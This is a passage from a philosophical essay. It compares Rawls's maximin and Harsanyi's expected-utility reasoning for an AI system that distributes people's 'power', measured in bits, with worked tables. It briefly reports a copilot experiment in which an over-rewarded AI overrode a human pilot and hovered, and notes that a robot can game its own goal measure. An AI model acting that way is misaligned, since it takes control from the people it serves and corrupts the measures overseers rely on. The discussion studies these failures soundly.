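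The model also leaves out harm that comes through other people's reactions, as with the secret ballot. C accounts for other people's behaviour, though, so accurately modelling how they respond to a new option could in principle capture this harm.

### Enjoyment and suffering

Control is at most a means to things people want for their own sake, such as good company and freedom from pain, but that alone doesn't rule it out as a primary good. Income is also a means, and Rawls never suggested that people value it for itself. There is some evidence that a lack of control is unpleasant in its own right. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) refers to studies in which people performing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and did better when they had more empowerment. These findings fit equally well with people disliking obstacles to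 whatever they were trying to do.

The objection has more force against a system that tries to increase control. Using an option usually means giving up others. Someone who buys a concert ticket has less money, and someone who has a child has committed years to it. An assistant that always preferred to keep options open would resist both. In a small experiment in 2020, Yuqing Du and colleagues rewarded a software copilot for increasing a human pilot's empowerment in a lunar-landing game. When they gave this reward too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because a craft in the air can still go anywhere.

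A commenter on *Reaction to “Empowerment is (almost) All We Need”*, an online reply to an essay by Jacob Cannell, defends empowerment as an approximation of what people want in the long run. The commenter concedes that the approximation becomes perfect only for someone who cares about the distant future as much as the present, and expects designers to learn people's short-term wants by other means. This is a large concession, because most of what people enjoy or suffer is short-term.

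Heitzig and Potham's measure avoids the worst of the problem because it counts goals a person can attain. A copilot that never let anyone land would reduce the pilot's capability for landing to zero. Heitzig and Potham argue that their robot might ask for confirmation before an irreversible step, but would eventually obey.

The measure deals less well with suffering, because it doesn't reflect how much pain matters to the person who has it. Suppose a man in constant pain can attain all of 64 possible goals except freedom from pain. His power is only 0.02 bits below the maximum of 6. If the designer instead lists each of the other 63 goals twice, once with the pain and once without, relieving his pain doubles the number of goals he can attain and adds a full bit to his power.

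This is not a problem for Rawls's theory, because it distributes means, leaves people to use them as they see fit, and does not treat a person's share of primary goods as a measure of their happiness. The same reasoning would not justify ignoring people's pain in an AI system that pursued only their power.

### Whether the score could be public

The second condition was that people can check who has more. Heitzig and Potham meet it in one respect, comparability across people, which they made an explicit aim in the 2025 version of their work. A capability is a probability, so it lies between 0 and 1 for everyone, and nobody can get a higher score simply by wanting things more intensely.

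But the probabilities come from the AI system's own models of the world and of how each person behaves. The 2025 version assumes that people act partly from habit and partly by imperfect calculation, and that their expectations about others reflect social norms. The accuracy of the calculation, β, may vary with the situation. Heitzig and Potham suggest estimating it from observations, and cite a study that classifies mental workload from recordings of brain activity.

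The measure can give different scores to two people whose circumstances look identical. Suppose two residents choose from the same menu of eight dishes, and the system assigns one β = 3 and the other β = 2. With ζ = 2, they have 2.1 bits and 1.1 bits. Sen would probably see this as a merit, since the second resident is less able to use the menu. Rawls would have a serious problem with it, because the second resident has no good way to contest her β, whereas anyone can look up a salary or read a job description. She may well also object to an official ranking of citizens by competence.

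The model may also be too optimistic. Heitzig and Potham warn that faults in training or in the choice of possible goals could lead to "wishful thinking", especially about human behaviour. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a robot maximising the measure can game the choice of goals.

Reasonable measures of control can disagree even when nobody manipulates them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 situations each and ranked the situations in each environment both by empowerment and by a score that rises with individual power. The average rank correlation was 0.58, meaning that roughly four in five pairs of situations appeared in the same order in both rankings. Every outcome in these simulations was a possible goal, so control over irrelevant outcomes could not drive the rankings further apart.

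Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also propose a check that uses records of what happened and needs only two figures: how often people attained the goal they were pursuing, and how often they would have attained it by chance. Suppose a kitchen offers eight dishes and serves residents the one they ordered 90 percent of the time, against 12.5 percent by chance. The meals served then carry at least 2.25 of a possible 3 bits of information about what residents ordered. If the kitchen ignored orders, the minimum would be zero.

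The two percentages are more informative than the bits. If a kitchen swapped its labels for fish and soup, the meals would reveal the orders perfectly, but everyone who ordered either dish would get the wrong one. The percentages are also easy for anyone to understand, and an outside auditor could verify them without trusting the AI system's model. However, someone still has to record what each person was trying to do. The records also cover only goals that people pursued, so a resident who gave up asking for fish years ago does not appear in them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend the check only for monitoring, because rewarding a system for its own measurements would corrupt them.

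Rawls's own index was not fully public either, since he never gave its weights. A power score could come closer to his standard if the people it covers agreed in advance on a short list of goals, such as leaving the building, reaching a doctor within a day, or overruling the system. Anyone could then test whether a given person can attain each goal. Such a list would work well for checking that everyone has a guaranteed minimum, but it would be much less useful for making the lowest score as high as possible, because that requires comparing people who can already do everything on the list.

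## How the veil of ignorance leads to maximin

Even if control over one's own life is a primary good, a just society would not necessarily have to maximize the smallest share of it, because people can want a good very much and still prefer a high average to a high minimum. Rawls therefore needed a further argument about how institutions should distribute primary goods. He gave several, the best known of which uses the maximin rule, but he later relied on others to defend the difference principle.

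### What the choosers know and want

The people in Rawls's original position do not know their own place in society, their values, or whether they are cautious or reckless by temperament. They also do not know how rich their society is, what kind of government it has, or which generation they belong to. They do know that resources are moderately scarce. In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls adds that they know conditions are good enough to make a constitutional democracy possible.

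The veil of ignorance leaves the parties nothing to bargain over. They all have the same information and reason equally well, so an argument that convinces one of them convinces everyone. Rawls therefore treats their agreement as the decision of one person picked at random.

Each chooser wants as many primary goods as possible. Rawls assumes that the choosers feel no envy, and he compares them to players who try to score as high as they can without caring how others score. In his later account he also excludes an unusual aversion to risk and a strong will to dominate others. There he describes the choosers as trustees, each acting for a citizen whose circumstances and values they do not know. A trustee has less freedom to gamble than someone deciding only for himself, so this description already makes caution more reasonable.

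Rawls gives the choosers a short list of principles, most of them from the history of political philosophy, which they compare two at a time. The main rival to his own principles is average utility, which Harsanyi favoured. Rawls does not claim that his principles would win against every conceivable alternative. Anyone who proposes a new one, such as a rule for distributing control, has to add it to the list and repeat the comparison.

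Rawls's simplest argument for the difference principle does not use the maximin rule. No chooser can expect more than an equal share, and none has a reason to accept less, so they start from equality. They would then allow inequalities that leave everyone better off, as when higher pay persuades people to spend ten years training as surgeons. But because everyone started out equal, Rawls thinks those who gain least have a kind of veto, so the better-off must be able to justify their advantage to them. He presents this argument only as an intuitive route to his principles. A veto on falling below equality would not by itself require society to raise the lowest position as far as it can.

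### Three conditions for using the maximin rule

Rawls points out that his two principles are the ones a person would choose if an enemy were going to assign them their place in society. No enemy does this, of course, and he says that the choosers should not reason from false premises. He also agrees that the maximin rule is a poor guide to most decisions under uncertainty. In *A Theory of Justice* he argues that it suits the original position because of three unusual features, which he takes from the economist William Fellner:

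- The choosers have no reliable way to estimate how likely the possible outcomes are.
- They care little about what they might gain above the minimum that the rule secures.
- The other options include outcomes that they could hardly accept.

A patient might face a choice like this between two drugs. One reliably restores normal health. The other is untested and might make her slightly fitter than she was before, or kill her. It seems sensible for her to compare only the worst outcomes and take the reliable drug.

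The case for ignoring probabilities weakens if she has good ones. If large trials showed that the new drug killed one patient in ten million and gave the rest a real benefit, a rule that considered only the deaths would discard most of what she knew. Rawls therefore has to explain why the choosers lack such information. In *Justice as Fairness* he notes that history contains more aristocracies, theocracies and dictatorships than democracies, but he does not think anyone could turn this into a well-founded probability about the choosers' own society. He assumes that a probability needs some basis in fact, and so sets aside the view that a rational person can always assign one. Harsanyi, whose choosers maximise expected utility, rejected this step. Rawls tried to rely as little as possible on the claim that probabilities are unavailable, and eventually gave this condition only a "relatively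 minor role".

If the choosers do care about gains above the secured minimum, the maximin rule can make them forgo a great deal. Rawls shows this with a series of choices. For each whole number n, one option yields either 0 or n, and the other yields either 1/n or 1. When n is 2, the first option yields 0 or 2 and the second yields 0.5 or 1, and a cautious person might well take the second. When n is a million, the first yields 0 or a million, and the second yields a millionth or 1. The maximin rule still selects the second, and Rawls concedes that this choice becomes irrational at some point.

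Rawls discusses a similar objection to the difference principle. The principle seems to allow the better-off to gain a billion dollars if the worst-off gain a penny, but to forbid it if the worst-off lose a penny. He replies that such choices do not arise in real societies with equal liberties and fair opportunities, because more education and open competition tend to reduce large inequalities. This reply depends on economic claims, so it doesn't automatically apply to other goods.

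Rawls's satisfactory minimum is the position of the least advantaged people in a society that follows his two principles. They would have equal liberties, fair opportunities and an adequate income. He thought a chooser who could be sure of all this would have little reason to risk it for more. Some readers thought he meant a natural threshold, such as subsistence, below which a person's utility falls sharply towards minus infinity, but he said in *Justice as Fairness* that he had never intended this.

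**Intolerable alternatives** give the choosers a reason to avoid risk. If the untested drug could at worst cause a mild headache, the patient would have no strong reason to avoid it. Rawls thinks the principle of average utility could sometimes allow a majority to restrict the religion or political rights of a small minority, if the majority gained enough. A chooser might belong to that minority, and Rawls says that anyone who gambled on being in the majority would show that they did not understand what religious conviction is. Utilitarians can reply that persecution would rarely raise average welfare. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls answers that even if they are right, the choosers would rather write the liberties into their principles than rely on an uncertain calculation.

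Not every condition has to hold completely. Rawls thinks the maximin rule makes sense if the alternatives are intolerable and the minimum is reasonably satisfactory, even if the choosers have some weak evidence about probabilities. Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence* objects that the rule is then unnecessary. If worse outcomes are unacceptable and a person doesn't care about better ones, probabilities make no difference. The patient who cares nothing about extra fitness would take the tested drug whatever the odds, and maximising expected utility would lead to the same choice.

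I think this objection is largely right, and Rawls accepted a version of it.

In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls allows that one could describe the choosers as maximising a utility function that falls steeply below the guaranteed level and is almost flat above it. He calls the maximin rule a "useful heuristic device" that they do not strictly need. He denies that this makes him a utilitarian, because he bases the function on what free and equal citizens need, whereas utilitarians traditionally start from people's actual preferences.

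The dispute is therefore mostly about the shape of this curve. Rawls discusses a model by Howe and Roemer in which groups can withdraw from the agreement and demand a new lottery once they know their positions. If people are neutral about risk, those below the mean income always want another draw, because on average it would give them the mean. Howe and Roemer concluded that the difference principle requires extreme risk aversion. Rawls replied that nobody wants to withdraw once their fundamental interests are safe. This reply works only if gains above that level matter much less to people.

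### Reasons that do not depend on the rule

In his 1974 article for economists studying optimal income taxation, Rawls promised reasons for the difference principle that were "completely independent" of the maximin rule for uncertain choices. *A Hobbesian Interpretation of the Rawlsian Difference Principle* (1976) likewise proposed a reading of his argument that does not need risk aversion. In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls called his earlier failure to explain the difference between the principle and the rule a serious fault. He admitted that Harsanyi and the economist Kenneth Arrow had "not unreasonably" taken him to rely on a great aversion to uncertainty, and he agreed that such an argument would be very weak.

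Another reason comes from what it means to make an agreement. The choosers agree to principles permanently, so they cannot try to recover a loss as a gambler can, and each must expect to honour the principles from whatever position they turn out to occupy. Rawls calls the difficulty of doing so the *strains of commitment*. A chooser can agree to average utility in good faith only if she would support the resulting institutions even if they suppressed her religion, however small she thinks that risk is. This argument rules out some gambles that a rational individual might take, and it doesn't rely on the maximin rule.

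*Publicity* is the requirement that citizens know which principles govern their institutions, so the choosers must consider how people would react to knowing them. Rawls thinks this counts against average utility because it requires long and speculative calculations, and people who stand to lose will distrust calculations made by those who stand to gain. Average utility also leaves basic rights open to renegotiation whenever circumstances change. Rawls compares the choosers to a company deciding on terms for its franchises. The company could bargain with each shop separately and demand more whenever one prospers, or it could permanently set the same percentage for all. He thinks the fixed percentage would serve even the company better, because the shops could invest without worrying that it would demand more if they succeeded.

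### The two comparisons

In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls divides the argument into two comparisons. In the first, the choosers compare his two principles, as a package, with average utility alone. All the reasoning about intolerable outcomes belongs to this comparison, and Rawls considers its result quite conclusive. But the choosers prefer the package mainly because it protects the basic liberties, and Rawls acknowledges that the maximin guidelines give little support to the difference principle itself.

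To test the difference principle separately, the choosers then compare the same package with a version that replaces only that principle. Rawls calls this version *restricted utility*, a mixed conception that maximises average utility above a social minimum. Since both options now rule out the worst outcomes, nobody can reject restricted utility as an intolerable gamble. Rawls also sets probabilities aside and writes that the maximin guidelines are "not used at all" in this comparison. A little later, however, he says his argument shows that the guaranteed level is satisfactory enough to support his principles. These remarks are hard to reconcile unless he means to keep the claim about a satisfactory minimum without using the maximin rule.

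Most of the work in this comparison falls to *reciprocity*. Suppose a society consists of two groups of equal size and can choose between four arrangements. The figures are yearly incomes in thousands of dollars, and income stands in for utility:

| Arrangement | More advantaged | Less advantaged | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Best for the less advantaged | 40 | 30 | 35 |
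| Highest average | 60 | 24 | 42 |
| Best for the more advantaged | 64 | 12 | 38 |

Restricted utility with a minimum of $22,000 selects the arrangement with the highest average, while the difference principle selects the one that is best for the less advantaged. Moving from equality to the latter benefits both groups, but beyond it the better-off can gain only if the less advantaged lose. Rawls argues that free and equal citizens would agree to stop there, because the better-off should not be better off at the expense of those who have less.

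Rawls admits that he has not shown this to be the only suitable idea of reciprocity, though he finds it hard to imagine another. One fairly obvious alternative requires that everyone do better than under equal division. The arrangement with the highest average passes this test, since it gives the less advantaged $24,000 instead of $20,000. He adds that nobody deserves their talents or the family they were born into, so people should profit from such luck only in ways that also benefit the least fortunate. But whether the least fortunate benefit again depends on what we compare their position with.

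Rawls argues more convincingly from what each principle requires of people. Under restricted utility, people who already have less must give up $6,000 a year, for life, so that others can have $20,000 more. They would need a great deal of sympathy for the better-off to accept this willingly. Under the difference principle, the better-off must forgo the $20,000, but they still have the higher income and know that the others accept their advantage because it benefits everyone. Rawls thinks people return benefits more readily than they make sacrifices out of sympathy, so the difference principle should be more stable.

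Rawls also says that the strains of commitment can become excessive in two ways. People may grow bitter and be ready to resort to violence, or they may withdraw from public life and stop regarding its principles as their own. He grants that a minimum covering essential needs would prevent the violence but doubts that it would prevent the withdrawal. The comparison therefore depends partly on a psychological claim about what makes people feel they belong to a society, for which he gives no empirical evidence, and partly on whether a more generous minimum would prevent the withdrawal.

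### Putting power in place of income and wealth

Much of the set-up still works if the choosers are distributing power. They can be just as ignorant of their own position, and a measure of power that does not require knowing anyone's actual goals suits people who do not know their own. Equality remains a natural starting point. The case for disregarding probabilities is no stronger or weaker than before.

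The assumption that each chooser wants as much control as possible needs more support. Some kinds of control, such as the flatmates' control of their thermostat, cannot increase for everyone at once, as income can. Rawls makes a similar point about status. Not everyone can have the highest rank, so people who seek a higher one support a scheme that gives others a lower one. Assuming that the choosers have no will to dominate does not help much, because someone without it may still want to set the temperature. A supporter of the argument has to show that enough control is of a kind that people can gain without taking it from one another.

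Reciprocity carries over well in such cases. Suppose ten islanders each have a rowing boat and can reach either of two harbours, so each has 1 bit of power over where they go. They pool their money to buy a ferry and make one of them captain. The passengers can now reach any of 8 harbours (3 bits) and the captain any of 16 (4 bits). The captain has more power than the others, but everyone has more than before, so the islanders have the same reason to accept this inequality as they would to accept an inequality of income that benefits everyone. No inequality in control of the thermostat helps both flatmates, so in that case the argument leads to equal control.

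Rawls's argument from the strains of commitment applies only in part to power. A person could hardly promise in good faith to accept an almost complete loss of control so that others could have more. But Rawls's worry about unrest is less relevant, because people who have lost nearly all their power may be unable to disrupt an arrangement they hate.

Publicity counts against a power score because citizens would find its model of each person's behaviour at least as hard to check as calculations of average utility.

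Ranking policies by total power can permit intolerable outcomes. It would place a policy that gave four people 0, 9, 9 and 9 bits, a total of 27, above one that gave each of them 4. The person with 0 bits might be confined to a room and unable to refuse anything done to them. The choosers have good reason to reject a principle that permits this, whatever they turn out to want. But a floor would also rule it out, so this reason does not favour maximin over maximising the total subject to that floor.

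The hardest condition to satisfy is that people care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum. Suppose the minimum is 4 bits, or 16 attainable outcomes, and a riskier policy offers most people 8 bits, or 256. A chooser who follows the maximin rule must regard the other 240 outcomes as relatively unimportant. This is plausible if the outcomes are lunches, but much less plausible if they are medical treatments, since the one that would cure the chooser may be among the 240. The choosers do not know what they will want, so they cannot tell whether the 16 guaranteed outcomes include the one that will matter most. This ignorance is why power appeals to them as a primary good, but it also makes it difficult to say how much power is enough.

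Measuring power in bits does not remove the difficulty, because going from 16 outcomes to 256 still counts as much as going from 1 to 16. Rawls needs gains above the minimum to add almost no value, but on this measure every additional bit adds the same amount.

Even if people cared little about having more power themselves, they might care a great deal about how much others had. Rawls wanted to limit economic inequality partly to stop a small group from dominating the rest. The maximin objective limits the power of those at the top only if this raises the worst-off person's power. If a designer's forecast of that person's power leaves out what powerful people might do later, the objective will not protect against them.

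The condition is easier to meet for particular abilities than for power in general. Rawls's own minimum is satisfactory because it contains things such as freedom of conscience, the vote and the right to personal property. Someone who can already practise her religion freely gains little from a slightly wider choice of places to worship, and could lose a great deal by risking that freedom. The same is true of being able to leave an institution, refuse an operation or appeal against a decision. Choosers would have strong reasons to secure abilities like these for everyone before considering how many other outcomes each person could attain.

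## Harsanyi's reply: an equal chance of being anyone, and expected utility

Harsanyi thought that people in the original position could protect themselves without a special rule of extreme caution. Someone who dreads losing the ability to leave an institution or refuse an operation can assign that loss a very low utility, and an ordinary expected utility calculation will then account for it. He and Rawls disagreed about whether this calculation makes sense behind the veil of ignorance and whether a just society would follow its result.

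### One chance in n of being each person

Harsanyi set out his model in papers of 1953 and 1955 and restated it in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* In a society of n people, the chooser's equal chance of being anyone is a probability of 1/n for each person's place. Her expected utility under a given social system is therefore

(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n,

which is also the average utility of the people in it.

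Harsanyi used the model to separate moral preferences from personal ones. A wealthy man who favours capitalism because he would be a minor official under socialism has a personal preference. His preference would be moral if he set aside what he knew about his own position and chose as though he might turn out to be anyone.

Harsanyi's description of this chance changed over time. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, notes that in 1953 the chooser might occupy any position in the distribution of income, while in a 1992 version she would also acquire the tastes of the person whose position she took. The difference affects how much a loss of power counts. A woman who has lived on a locked ward for thirty years, for example, may no longer want to leave. A chooser who imagines living there with ordinary wishes would count the locked door as a heavy loss, but one who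 imagines having this woman's wishes too would hardly count it at all. The 1992 version can therefore justify a loss of control on grounds of average utility once people have got used to it. The calculations below avoid this problem by assuming that everyone gets the same utility from the same amount of power.

### Harsanyi's counterexamples

Harsanyi's best-known example concerns a New Yorker with two job offers. One job is tedious, badly paid and in New York. The other is excellent but in Chicago, and to take it she must fly there the next day, with a tiny risk that the plane will crash. Dying in a crash is worse than having a poor job in New York, so the maximin rule requires her to stay, however safe the flight and however good the Chicago job. A person who applied the rule consistently could never cross a street. Harsanyi argued that the rule goes wrong because it lets a single event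 determine the whole decision, no matter how unlikely that event is. He accepted that the rule sometimes gives sensible results, but only where maximising expected utility would give nearly the same ones.

Rawls had already conceded that the maximin rule is a poor guide to most decisions, so Harsanyi also needed examples about societies. In one example, two patients have pneumonia, but there is only enough antibiotic to treat one of them. The first is otherwise healthy, and the second has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer with the drug. Harsanyi argued that under the difference principle the drug should go to the cancer patient, as the less fortunate of the two, while under utilitarianism and common sense it should go to the otherwise healthy one.

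This example gives a different result when the maximin objective is applied to power. Suppose the first patient would have 8 bits after recovering, the second would have 3, and a dead person has 0. Whoever gets the drug, the other dies, so the lowest figure is 0 either way and the maximin objective ranks the two choices equal. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the survivors, which favours treating the healthier patient. The results differ because Harsanyi asked who was worse off before the treatment, whereas the maximin objective compares the positions people end up in.

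Another of his examples carries over better to power. A society has spare resources that it cannot divide between two uses. It can pay for advanced mathematics for an exceptionally gifted student, or for training that might teach a man with a severe intellectual disability to tie his shoelaces. Suppose, similarly, that an AI tutor has time for only one of them, and can raise the student from 3 bits of power to 8 or the man from 1 bit to 1.1. The maximin objective favours helping the man because he has the least power, and it would still do so if a thousand students stood to gain. He can then attain slightly more than 2 outcomes instead of 2, while the student misses the chance to go from 8 outcomes to 256. Average power is 2.05 bits if the tutor helps the man and 4.5 if it helps the student.

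Rawls replied in 1974 that he had not meant his criterion for small-scale cases. Harsanyi thought this a very weak defence, but he found maximin useful as an approximation. An economist who uses it to study income tax needs few comparisons between different people's utilities. If she found that the top marginal rate should be 50 percent under maximin, a utilitarian could infer that the right rate was probably a little lower.

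### Average utility is not average power

Policy A has the highest average power of the three policies for four people, but a follower of Harsanyi does not have to choose it. That would follow only if every extra bit had the same value to the chooser. The table shows each policy's average utility for three ways of valuing I bits of power:

| Utility of I bits | Policy A (1, 8, 8, 8) | Policy B (3, 5, 5, 5) | Policy C (4, 4, 4, 4) | First choice |
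|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 6.25 | 4.5 | 4.0 | A |
| −2^(−I) | −0.128 | −0.055 | −0.0625 | B |
| −2^(−2I) | −0.0625 | −0.0046 | −0.0039 | C |

In the second row, a person who can attain k outcomes has utility −1/k. Going from 2 outcomes to 4 adds 0.25, while going from 128 to 256 adds only about 0.004. In the third row, utility is −1/k², so the value of further outcomes falls even faster. All three choosers assume an equal chance of being anyone and maximise expected utility, but each prefers a different policy.

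Arrow (1973) argued in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* that the utilities in Harsanyi's calculation can already include an aversion to risk. He was replying to Rawls, who had supposed that people in the original position would choose average utility only if they were neutral about risk. On Arrow's view, someone who considers only the worst outcome is just extremely risk-averse.

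Harsanyi uses utility as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern defined it, which economists estimate from a person's choices between gambles. Rawls objected that such choices reflect a taste for gambling, and that this taste has no moral significance. Harsanyi replied that the choices show how much things matter to people. If a man pays $5 for one chance in a thousand of winning $1,000, he values $1,000 at least a thousand times as much as $5, probably because he badly needs it.

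That is one explanation of the purchase, but the man may just enjoy lotteries, and we cannot tell which from his choice alone. A utility curve for power would have the same problem if designers estimated it from the gambles people accept. They could not tell whether someone who risks losing options does not need them or is merely bold.

### How much risk aversion amounts to maximin

The last two rows of the table belong to one family of utilities,

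u = −2^(−ξI),

where ξ (xi) measures how strongly the chooser dislikes risk. If a designer uses the same formula to rank distributions among people, ξ becomes an inequality-aversion parameter, and Heitzig and Potham's AI objective has a similar form.

A *certainty equivalent* makes these utilities easier to read. It is the amount of power that would be exactly as good, if the chooser could have it for certain, as an equal chance of being anyone under the policy. Setting the utility of this amount equal to the average utility gives

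I* = −(1/ξ) log2(mean of 2^(−ξI)).

For the three policies, in bits:

| ξ | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 6.25 | 4.50 | 4 |
| 1 | 2.97 | 4.19 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 3.88 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.20 | 3.20 | 4 |

The figures for A and B approach the lowest amounts of power under those policies, 1 bit and 3 bits. A short argument shows that this always happens. Let m be the lowest amount. No one's term in the mean is larger than 2^(−ξm), so the mean is at most 2^(−ξm), and I* is at least m. The worst-off person's term alone brings the sum to at least 2^(−ξm), so the mean is at least 2^(−ξm)/n. Therefore

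m ≤ I* ≤ m + log2(n)/ξ.

With four people, log2(n) is 2, so the certainty equivalent exceeds the minimum by at most 2 bits at ξ = 1 and by at most 0.2 bits at ξ = 10. As ξ grows, this gap shrinks toward zero, and the policy with the highest minimum eventually ranks first. The maximin objective is therefore the limit of Harsanyi's calculation as risk aversion increases without bound.

In a particular case, a finite aversion is enough to give the same result. Policy A ranks first up to about ξ = 0.49, policy B from there to log2(3) (about 1.58), and policy C above that. But a chooser with ξ = 2 is already very cautious. She values a coin toss between 2 outcomes and 256 at about 1.5 bits, which is less than the value of having 3 outcomes for certain. With an equal chance of being the student or the man, she would also want the AI tutor to help the man, even though he would gain only 0.1 bits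 and the student would forgo 5. At ξ = 1 she would want it to help the student.

The certainty equivalent also depends on the number of people. Suppose one person has 1 bit and everyone else has 8, as under policy A, but in a population of about a million (2^20). At ξ = 2 the certainty equivalent is 7.99 bits, compared with 2.00 when there are four people. The chance of being the one person with 1 bit is so small that even a very cautious chooser gives it little weight. To bring the certainty equivalent within 1 bit of the minimum, ξ would have to be about 20. A designer who wants a risk-averse average to protect a single person therefore has to increase ξ as the population grows, whereas the maximin objective ranks such a distribution by its lowest figure whatever the population size.

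This family of utilities also cannot represent Rawls's satisfactory minimum. Adding 10 bits to everyone's power under every policy would not change how the policies rank, so the chooser is as reluctant to gamble between 11 and 18 bits as between 1 and 8. Someone who accepts Harsanyi's method can instead adopt the curve Rawls had in mind, which flattens above the guaranteed level, but then has to specify that level.

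### Whether the choosers may use probabilities

Rawls accepted that if people in the original position assigned probabilities at all, equal ones would be reasonable, but he thought they had no factual basis for assigning any.

Harsanyi answered that a rational person cannot avoid using probabilities. Suppose someone can choose one of two free bets on an election, one paying $100 if a certain candidate wins and the other paying the same if she loses. A person who chooses the first acts as though her chance of winning is at least one half, and a person who chooses the second acts as though it is at most one half. Bayesian decision theorists have proved that people whose choices meet a few consistency conditions act as though they maximise expected utility with some set of probabilities. One condition is that a person who prefers X to Y and Y to Z must prefer X to Z. Another is that they must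 prefer a given chance of a better prize to the same chance of a worse one.

The maximin rule ranks taking either bet and refusing both as equally good, because the worst outcome of each option is getting nothing. Yet it would be foolish to refuse a free chance of $100. People who follow the rule violate the second consistency condition, so no set of probabilities describes their choices. Harsanyi concluded that they in effect give the worst possibility a probability of one or nearly one. This is not quite accurate, because one bet pays nothing if the candidate loses and the other pays nothing if she wins, and these outcomes cannot both be nearly certain.

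Rawls could still reject the conditions for a choice as unusual as this one. Whether probabilities can express every uncertainty is, in Arrow's words, a "recurrent and unresolved controversy". *The Harsanyi-Rawls debate*, a summary of a 2021 paper, places the two sides in different traditions of choice under ignorance. Harsanyi follows Pierre-Simon Laplace, who assigned equal probabilities to possibilities when nothing favours one over another, and Rawls uses a version of the statistician Abraham Wald's maximin rule. The paper defends Rawls's side on the practical grounds that his rule requires less information and is easier for people who disagree about values to agree on. These are reasons for a society to adopt the rule as a convention, which is a weaker claim than that rational individuals would choose it.

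Other positions lie between assigning equal probabilities and assigning none. Chung (2022), in *When utilitarianism dominates justice as fairness*, describes work by Stefansson in which choosers who prefer known odds to unknown ones arrive at a form of utilitarianism that favours more equal distributions. Stefansson suggests that small changes to the model alter the result so much that the veil of ignorance cannot settle the debate.

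Harsanyi had a second defence, which does not depend on what the choosers could know. Equal probabilities can express the moral principle that everyone's interests deserve the same weight at the start. On this reading, the probabilities are not estimates, so the lack of evidence for them does not matter.

But the maximin objective is also impartial, since its ranking does not depend on which person is worst off. Giving everyone the same weight at the start therefore does not by itself lead to averaging their utilities. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, argues that Harsanyi's reasoning cannot fully derive utilitarianism from impartiality. Weithman also credits Mongin with an argument that treating people equally does not require equal probabilities.

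### Gains to some and losses to others

Rawls also objected that utilitarianism treats a society like a single person and so neglects the separateness of persons. This objection still applies if the choosers may use probabilities. Rawls connected it with Immanuel Kant's principle that we should treat people as ends and never merely as means.

Harsanyi found the connection forced. To use someone merely as a means, in the natural sense, is to make their body or abilities serve other people without proper concern for that person. A doctor who gives a scarce drug to the patient who will benefit more does not use the other patient in this way. If putting a large need ahead of a small one wronged the person with the small need, putting the small need first would wrong the person with the large need even more.

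This reply assumes that nobody has a prior claim to what society is distributing. That assumption may hold when an AI system offers people new options, but it is less plausible when the system takes away control they already have. Suppose the system switches from policy C to policy A. The first person goes from 16 attainable outcomes to 2 so that the others can go from 16 to 256. That person loses 14 outcomes, some of which they may have been relying on, rather than just missing out on new ones.

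Harsanyi accepted that a utilitarian may sometimes have to concentrate power. He thought economic growth in many poor countries could not begin unless the government acquired a good deal of power, perhaps at some cost to civil liberties, and he refused to rule this out in advance. But he said this did not justify the complete suppression of liberties under the dictatorships of his time. Rawls's priority of liberty applies only under reasonably favourable conditions, so he and Harsanyi may disagree less about very poor countries than about rich ones.

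Rawls and Harsanyi also disagreed about who could complain. Rawls thought that a choice based on the maximin rule would be easier to justify to one's descendants. Harsanyi thought the opposite, because anyone except the worst-off person might have lost a life-saving drug or an education for the sake of a trivial benefit to someone else. As Chung explains it, Rawls's answer is that people who are better off have already received advantages to which they had no prior claim. This is a good answer when they forgo a luxury, but much less convincing when they forgo a life-saving drug.

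In Chung's model of an economy, if people's productive abilities differ enough, utilitarianism gives every member of society more well-being than Rawls's principles do, so nobody has to lose for the benefit of others. This is possible because the difference principle maximises the primary goods of the least advantaged, and people with more primary goods may still have less well-being. An AI system that raised the lowest level of power as far as possible could similarly leave everyone less happy than a different system would. But the lowest level of power would be at least as high as under any alternative.

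Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls–Harsanyi Dispute*, concludes that neither side wins. He argues that Rawls and Harsanyi reached different principles because they wanted to model different moral ideals, whereas many commentators treat the dispute as one about the correct use of decision theory. His account of their disagreement over probabilities is persuasive. Harsanyi regarded equal chances as a way of giving everyone equal weight, while Rawls wanted a choice that did not depend on social and historical accidents. But anyone who adopts Harsanyi's ideal must still decide how quickly additional power loses value, and the three policies show that this can matter as much as the choice between the two ideals.

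### Buchak's intermediate position

Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, keeps Harsanyi's equal probabilities but changes his decision rule. She argues that a rational person may give worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities.

In Buchak's example, a job at a start-up has a 20 percent chance of giving a utility of 1, a 50 percent chance of 4, a 29 percent chance of 6 and a 1 percent chance of 7. The average is 4.01, slightly above the utility of 4 from a safe job. Buchak calculates the same average in steps. The person is sure of at least 1, and has an 80 percent chance of a further 3, a 30 percent chance of another 2 and a 1 percent chance of 1 more. She then replaces each probability p with a weight r(p), where r is the person's *risk function*. If r(p) = p², the weights are 0.64, 0.09 and 0.0001, so the start-up is worth 1 + 1.92 + 0.18 + 0.0001, or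 about 3.10, and a person with this risk function keeps the safe job.

For a distribution among people, p is the share of the population that receives a given step. Under policy A everyone has at least 1 bit, and three quarters of the people have 7 more. With r(p) = p², this second step has a weight of 9/16. If each bit has the same value, the policies are worth:

| | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
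| Policy A | 1 + 7 × 9/16 | 4.94 |
| Policy B | 3 + 2 × 9/16 | 4.13 |
| Policy C | 4 | 4.00 |

These are weighted averages, with weights of 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16 from the worst-off person to the best-off. The worst-off person counts seven times as much as the best-off, and policy A still comes first. With r(p) = p³, the weight of the second step falls to 27/64, the values become 3.95, 3.84 and 4.00, and policy C comes first.

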